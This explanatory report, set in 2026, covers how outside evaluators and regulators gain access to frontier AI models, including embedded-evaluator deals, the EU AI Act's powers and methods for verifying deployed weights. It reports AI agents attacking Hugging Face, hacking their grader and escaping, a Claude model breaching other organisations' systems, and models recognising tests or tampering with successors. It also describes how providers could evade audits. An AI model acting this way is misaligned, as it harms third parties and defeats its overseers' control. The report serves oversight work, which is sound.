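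The *Frontier Risk Report* removed the right of approval but let companies leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether any company besides the four that stayed joined and then left after seeing its results. METR also says that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

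Money is a smaller part of the problem, at least for METR. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, but METR refuses payment for this work. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments. It still accepts model access and free computing credits from developers, and money from other sources can't buy access to an unreleased model.

METR has publicly criticized a developer it depends on for access. In May 2026 METR (2026) said that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that a survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic kept working with METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and reviewed two sections of the next risk report that autumn.

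Refusals of access are much harder to see. METR's confidentiality guide warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. This caution makes sense for protecting secrets, but the public may never learn that a company turned an evaluator away.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test closed models under voluntary agreements, which have sometimes given them more access than private groups get under theirs. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic let both bodies test several versions of their safeguards and gave them classifier scores, design details and lists of known weaknesses. With this access, the two bodies could examine the safeguards separately from the model.

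Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to audit every frontier developer. They would rather have private auditors do most of the audits under public supervision, as in finance. This would end the dependence on developers' goodwill only if the public supervisor had the power to require an audit, which these voluntary agreements don't provide.

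Government evaluators do not always get more time than private ones. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private group, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

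## The 2026 pledges to place evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By December, OpenAI had agreed terms with four groups and was arguing publicly with one of them about what those terms meant.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI systems were getting better at building their successors. Another was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He wanted companies to begin with embedded evaluators, outside assessors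 who work inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was giving such evaluators permanent access to its safety practices.

In his argument for evaluators, Amodei acknowledges that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, thought this sentence supported her case more than anything she had published that year (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). She also complained that he never says who he would explain his models to.

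OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The phrase is imprecise, because companies don't show every employee everything, but an employee can usually ask a colleague on another team what went wrong last week, or come across a problem while looking for something else.

Others soon tried to make the promises more specific. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions for the two companies to meet. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' work, and at least one of OpenAI's four groups is using it to document its own terms.

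OpenAI published a list too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counted four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is hard to justify when assessors find that a training method rewards deception. Nobody outside the company could exploit that finding, and the public would learn of the fault only once the company could announce a fix.

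Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has continued. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a report METR published in November on how Anthropic uses AI to significantly speed up its model development. The report worried people in the field, and some called for new regulation. In the same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and set out voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

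### Why the final checkpoint comes too late

Evaluators have often received a model's final checkpoint shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model. Third, models recognise when they are being tested.

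Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. This is a strong point about timing, but it doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff had all the access they needed, and the agents still escaped. Embedded evaluators would more plausibly help outsiders learn more after an incident. METR and Redwood Research needed three visits to get enough data, while people already on site would have known what records existed.

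Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Even so, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The paper proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. It borrows many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

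### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce. Its protocols cover on-site security, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

| Group | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many old transcripts, and documents arguing that the models are safe |
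| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | For the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers to talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints to question, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
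| Goodfire | What happens inside models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Access for Goodfire's researchers to analyse the models' internals with their own software |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December, and OpenAI had to approve each of them. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly.

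Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The committee gets the complete report.

The ban on publishing findings about internal models matters a great deal if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, a few committee members would know but the public would not. OpenAI can reasonably keep an unreleased product's abilities from its competitors, but that doesn't explain why it needs to withhold a finding about the quality of its own tests, which Transluce could state without describing the model.

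*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that Apollo Research negotiated, in which six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo designed the project to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans two public reports, one on the first claim and one on the other three.

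In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's rules for those reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These two reasons may be hard to tell apart in practice, since most evidence of a fault inside a company is confidential. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

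These projects are long for the field. Six weeks is about 30 working days, minus the holidays, and four months is more than 80. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that gave evaluators more than 20.

METR's role was less settled. OpenAI said it intended to hold two assessments with METR but had only preliminarily agreed to the second, on the systems that monitor its models. In the first, METR would set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try. That is more freedom than choosing among prepared documents, but only within the one training run and the resources that both sides had agreed on in advance.

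Goodfire is the group best equipped to read the model's computation, and its agreement with OpenAI comes closest to white-box access. The agreement may be the first of its kind at a frontier developer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

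### Conversations with employees

Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

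Attestation has some advantages for the public. An engineer's offhand remark may be wrong or out of date, but critics can hold OpenAI responsible for a formal statement that turns out to be false. However, evaluators lose much of what makes conversation useful, because people who know about an embarrassing mistake are less likely to mention it if their employer has to hear about the conversation first.

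Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four groups could really talk to staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

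Even approved employees may be cautious. OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to its oversight bodies about the effect on their former colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that their dismissal left people unsure whether this was still allowed. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Their account is disputed, and they acknowledge that there are other versions. But employees who don't know which version is true could still decide that talking to an evaluator is risky.

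### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen also said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during talks. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

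Nightingale sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test, and was less than OpenAI had announced in November, which was already less than Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. The talks were still going on in early December.

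The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Chen referred to "initial" access, and OpenAI's November announcement had listed materials only for the first stage, so more could follow later. But even that first list included several models, checkpoints, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced even for the first stage.

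Such a narrow scope would be a serious problem given what Apollo has to establish. Data from one part of a training run could show whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but it would be almost no help in determining whether any model had misbehaved while OpenAI's staff were using it. If there had been three such incidents and Apollo could search a randomly chosen tenth of the records, it would have a 27% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³). If OpenAI picked the tenth, nobody could calculate the chance, and finding no incidents would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

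According to Faisal, OpenAI opposes government-led oversight because it believes the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and it proposes assessments by groups like Apollo instead. OpenAI's case is weaker if those groups say they can't see enough to reach a conclusion.

### How much still depends on OpenAI

OpenAI chose the four evaluators and decides what each of them sees. None of them can force OpenAI to grant access. METR has the most say over its own work, but only within the agreed boundaries. Transluce's right of appeal has some value because the committee that hears it belongs to the foundation's board rather than to the team whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

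The evaluators can check whether material is genuine and complete more easily than they could with a public account. METR can query checkpoints itself and compare their behaviour with OpenAI's records. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models and see whether the company's tests give similar results. Missing material is harder to detect, especially without access to Slack or free conversation with staff. The evaluators should also understand more of what they see, since they can read raw reasoning and internal documents, and Apollo can question the researchers who did the work.

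The clearest improvement is that Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls its version of this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal. By contrast, a company could drop out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* without the public knowing. If readers learn that OpenAI withheld the records of internal use, they will know not to trust a reassuring statement about internal use, though they still won't know what the records contain.

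Evaluators may not always exercise this right in full. Like METR, Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes for broader access in early 2027 and the two have not settled the details. Meinke's complaint shows that at least one evaluator will risk the relationship, and Chen's reply shows that the company may resent such complaints.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible groups, but should also say plainly that this doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as honouring its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord gives six companies until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. If agreements like these satisfy the accord, a company can meet the deadline and still refuse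 any request its auditor makes.

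## Legal powers to compel access to a model

OpenAI can turn down any request from the evaluators it has let in. But since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks this among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. By early December, the Commission had apparently not used the power.

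### From a question to a fine

The Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and a case can go through five steps:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. An explanation on the Commission's website, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes such talks as the office's first choice for checking compliance.
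2. The Commission formally requests documents or other information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
3. The AI Office evaluates the model itself, after consulting a board of the EU's member states.
4. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
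5. The Commission fines the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on only two grounds. One is that the company's answers were not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. The other is a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as a loss of control over a model, especially if the Commission's scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

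Refusing access or giving misleading answers is an offence in itself. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if it sees clear signs of a breach.

Developers generally have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

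### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, gives the details. It allows the European Commission to ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees".

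On paper, this goes further than any access outside evaluators are known to have had to a closed frontier model. The power to change the system's state would presumably cover steering, and employee-level access could also cover earlier checkpoints and the developer's own interpretability tools. The Commission may also interview a company's staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), a freedom Apollo's evaluators do not have at OpenAI.

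The regulation also covers ways a company might obstruct an evaluation while appearing to cooperate. The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so a company can't comply by offering an interface too slow to use. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so the company doesn't learn the test questions.

Access under these powers has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. A company could argue that the Commission doesn't need the weights to find out how often a model refuses harmful requests. That argument would be much weaker if the Commission were testing whether the model was hiding something.

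### Who may examine the model and what the public learns

The Commission can send its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose the experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint them directly from its scientific panel. According to the Commission, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve for two years. They include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Daniel Paleka, who helped recover part of OpenAI's models through the public API.

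Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and any ownership, management, staff or resources they share. This makes sense, but many of the people with recent experience of unreleased models got it through agreements with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, is on the panel, and Apollo has such an agreement with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude people in his position, but a developer can object to an expert and could cite the expert's contract with a competitor.

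Experts must keep what they see confidential and have adequate security. Article 78 protects trade secrets, including source code, and requires authorities to delete data when they no longer need it. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a company to mark the secrets in each document, justify the markings and provide a readable version with the secrets removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose material over the company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure and gives at least a week's notice.

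The Commission therefore has the final say over what stays secret, subject to the courts, whereas OpenAI's contracts let OpenAI block some findings. But neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. If it found nothing wrong, or settled the matter quietly, the public might learn little about the model.

### What the Commission has done so far

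Before August, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. It sought access to Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos, for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Anthropic may have agreed partly because the Commission's new powers were about to take effect.

The first reported use of those powers came in early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests for information sent to several leading developers, which the Commission did not name. It asked how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

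The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a Claude model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both developers had already provided documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So the Commission had reached the second of the five steps with these two companies and had not demanded access to their models.

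The investigations may depend on whether an exemption for research applies. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts them outside the Commission's authority. But Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

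Apollo has argued that the exemption covers only the time before any kind of deployment, so it ends once a company starts using a model internally. Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. He thinks the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require companies to report similar incidents in future.

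Apollo's reading fits the wording fairly well, since a model that a company's staff use every day is arguably in service. It would also make the Act much more useful to outsiders. If the exemption lasted until public release, the Commission could demand the weights of a released model but might have no power over the stronger model the company was using internally.

### Illinois, New York and California

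American states require developers to publish information, and only Illinois also requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains the audit terms in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including complete versions of documents it has published with parts blacked out.

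However, the developer can restrict how the auditor takes notes and copies or removes material. It can also require the auditor to read everything on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. These limits protect trade secrets but could make a careful audit harder. If an auditor can't keep a copy of a test report, she will struggle to notice if the developer changes it before her next visit.

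Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Latham & Watkins describe it as a check on compliance with the whole law, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as a check on compliance with only the section on safety frameworks. On DLA Piper's reading, the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed rules it wrote itself. The auditor would need documents and interviews, but might never have a reason to ask for the weights.

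Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper points out that the law doesn't explicitly entitle any state body to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The attorney general could presumably ask for it in a lawsuit, but without one, the state may know less about the company than a private auditor does.

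California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to tell the state about serious incidents. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but neither law makes it hire any.

| Law | What it provides | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand information and access to a model | Powers in force since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
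| Illinois SB 315 | Published documents, incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Published documents and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 | Published documents and incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 | $1 million |

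All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies then check their claims. This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which rules will work. But checking is hard without a right to examine the model or an auditor's report, and the Carnegie report accepts that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

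Disclosure laws still let the state seek penalties from developers that break them, whereas a developer that misleads the public in a voluntary blog post may suffer only embarrassment. Illinois and California also protect employees who report dangers, and Illinois requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries cover some of what the EU's research exemption may leave out, though the developers write them.

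### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Authorities can also use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

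An investigation into deception suits this subject well because the FTC can compare a company's public statements with its internal records. Those records could show, for example, that the company's own tests had found a safeguard unreliable even though its system card called it reliable. But the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the public learns the company's answers only if a case follows or the company discloses them.

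A private party can get access by suing. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had trained models on its articles without permission. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their work on one of the machines, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the work, but not the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers couldn't use it to trace where the newspaper's articles had been used. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the work deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the lawyers had requested.

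In November 2025 a magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with details that could identify users removed. OpenAI wanted to search them itself and provide only the relevant ones, arguing that almost none had anything to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The newspaper's lawyers could therefore decide for themselves which conversations mattered, something few evaluators of a closed model have been able to do.

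A protective order allowed only the lawyers, their experts and a few others to see this material. The public could read letters and rulings about the dispute, but not the training data or the conversations. Such evidence may become public if a party uses it at trial, though judges can keep trade secrets sealed and many cases settle first. The inspection also covered only what was relevant to copyright. Lawyers looking for copied articles have no reason, and usually no right, to investigate whether the model deceives its users.

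### Staff, computers and expertise

The Commission has more legal power than its staff can easily use. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office employed more than 140 people earlier in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In July the Commission announced another 38. Christoph cites a report that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

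Computing power is probably a smaller problem, because the Commission can run its tests on the developer's servers and specify how much capacity it needs. If it took a copy of the weights instead, it would need its own powerful hardware and very good security.

The Commission could demand a developer's interpretability tools, but it would also need people who know when the tools' results are misleading, and they are harder to find. Illinois may have a similar difficulty in 2028. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

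The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Most of the companies whose weights the Commission might want to see are American.

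## Checking that the inspected model is the deployed one

If the Commission uses its powers and a developer gives its inspectors a file of weights, the inspectors still need to know whether customers get their answers from the same weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call it "fairwashing" when a provider gives users a biased model but switches to an unbiased one during an audit. Many mismatches would have more innocent causes, such as a model update after the inspection or a fault that sends some requests to the wrong servers, as happened with Claude in 2025.

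Inspectors also need to know that the developer has shown them everything relevant. It might use a second model for some customers, load a small set of extra weights on top of the main ones, or change the model's behaviour with prompts and classifiers, which don't alter the weights.

| Method | What it shows | What an inspector must still trust | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Two files of weights are identical | That the company serves the file it hashed | Almost nothing | Routine for files |
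| Comparing outputs | Two services behave alike | The reference service, and that the provider doesn't recognise the test | Cents per test | Usable against resellers |
| Secure hardware | A machine ran particular software and weights | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and any code nobody could read | 1–3% of speed if well configured | On sale, with a pilot on a closed Google model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | Particular weights produced a particular output | The cryptography | Minutes per reply | Research, on models of up to about 13 billion weights |
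| Proof of training history | The weights came from a stated training process | The cryptography, and the description of the data | About 15 minutes per training step | Research, on small networks |

### A published hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. If an inspector hashes the file she examined and gets the string the developer published for its deployed model, the two files are identical. Nobody else has to see the weights. Hashing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take about an hour and a half at one gigabyte per second.

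The weakness is that the provider computes the published hash itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with companies that fine-tune models for clients. It requires the provider to publish the hash of its base model before agreeing to any contract, because at that point the provider can't yet tailor an attack to a particular client. A developer could likewise publish a hash before an inspection, so that it couldn't pick one afterwards to match whichever model the inspectors liked.

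A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the file produced the reply a customer received. Companies may also serve a compressed copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The copy has a different hash from the original even if it behaves almost identically.

### Comparing outputs

Outsiders can instead compare the deployed model's behaviour with the inspected model's. This matters most with companies that sell access to other developers' models, because they can save money by secretly running a smaller or compressed one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of detecting such substitutions.

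Asking a model to identify itself worked badly. Models could often name their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make one model claim to be another. Classifiers trained on the models' text did no better than guessing at telling a model from its compressed copy. A statistical test that compared many replies token by token could detect some substitutions, but not when the compressed copy wrote only a fifth of the replies. Comparing token probabilities revealed much more, but the tester needs her own copy of the model, which rules this method out for most closed models.

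Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have since made text-only testing cheaper. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compare how often it gives each answer with the frequencies from a service they trust. These frequencies vary by model, so one might choose 7 in 60% of its replies and another in 35%. Using five questions and 250 requests, they detected most complete substitutions among 16 models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per test on the four models they priced. A change in settings can also produce a positive result, and the test can't distinguish this from a change of model.

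A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. If the developer itself is under suspicion, an outsider has nothing to compare its API with unless an inspector recorded answers from the model she examined. She could then ask the same questions through an ordinary account every week. But the developer could learn to recognise a small set of repeated questions and send only those to the genuine model.

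### Hardware that vouches for its software

The secure enclaves that evaluators have tried can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software a machine is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
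3. The chip signs the list of hashes, together with a fresh random number from the outsider, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software she has read or trusts.

Outsiders can check which weights a server has loaded without seeing them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that runs public code and hashes whatever weights it loads. Outsiders can confirm that the code hashes the weights correctly, so they can trust the hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and describes a system that signs a statement for each reply, linking the model, system prompt, input and output. This connects the reply to a specific model file, which a published hash alone can't do.

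Attestation can also help to show that nothing is missing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a scheme that hashes the prompt template, the software and its security settings as well as the weights. A verifier then compares the hashes with a public list of approved versions. The attestation covers only components inside the enclave, so it won't cover a safety classifier that runs on another server.

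In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that links a model's audit to the replies users later receive. An enclave runs the auditor's tests and publishes the score with the model's hash, and each reply comes with evidence that the audited model produced it. Their prototype ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion weights on CPUs, at 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU.

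Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which has removed most of that performance loss. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output when a server handled 64 requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% on well-configured machines, but 30–40% with standard serving software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

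Inspectors still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that someone with physical access to a machine can forge some attestations, so inspectors also depend on whoever guards the data centre, which may be the company under inspection. An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it, so a developer could give inspectors genuine attestations and run a different model for the public on other machines, unless customers' software required and checked an attestation with every reply.

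### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. The provider commits to its weights by publishing a string that, like a hash, ties it to those weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given output from a given input. The checker doesn't need to trust the provider's chips or the people guarding them.

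Such a proof is quick to check but slow to make, because it has to cover every step of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues say proofs typically multiply the work by a thousand or more, and that one earlier system took around 15 minutes for language models of up to 13 billion weights. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving GPT-2 Large's calculation for 16 tokens took about 526 seconds on ordinary processors. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues cut the proving time for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model to 131 seconds, and checking the result took less than half a second. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many weights as that model for every token. Liang and colleagues' proofs also strictly apply only to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers.

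Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that needs much less computation. The server commits to all its activations for a reply. The checker then picks one number in the output at random and recalculates it from the weights and activations that feed into it. She picks one of those activations and does the same, continuing back to the input. For example, if a neuron she checks receives activations of 4 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −1, its total must be 2 − 1 = 1, so she will catch a server that has committed to 1.6.

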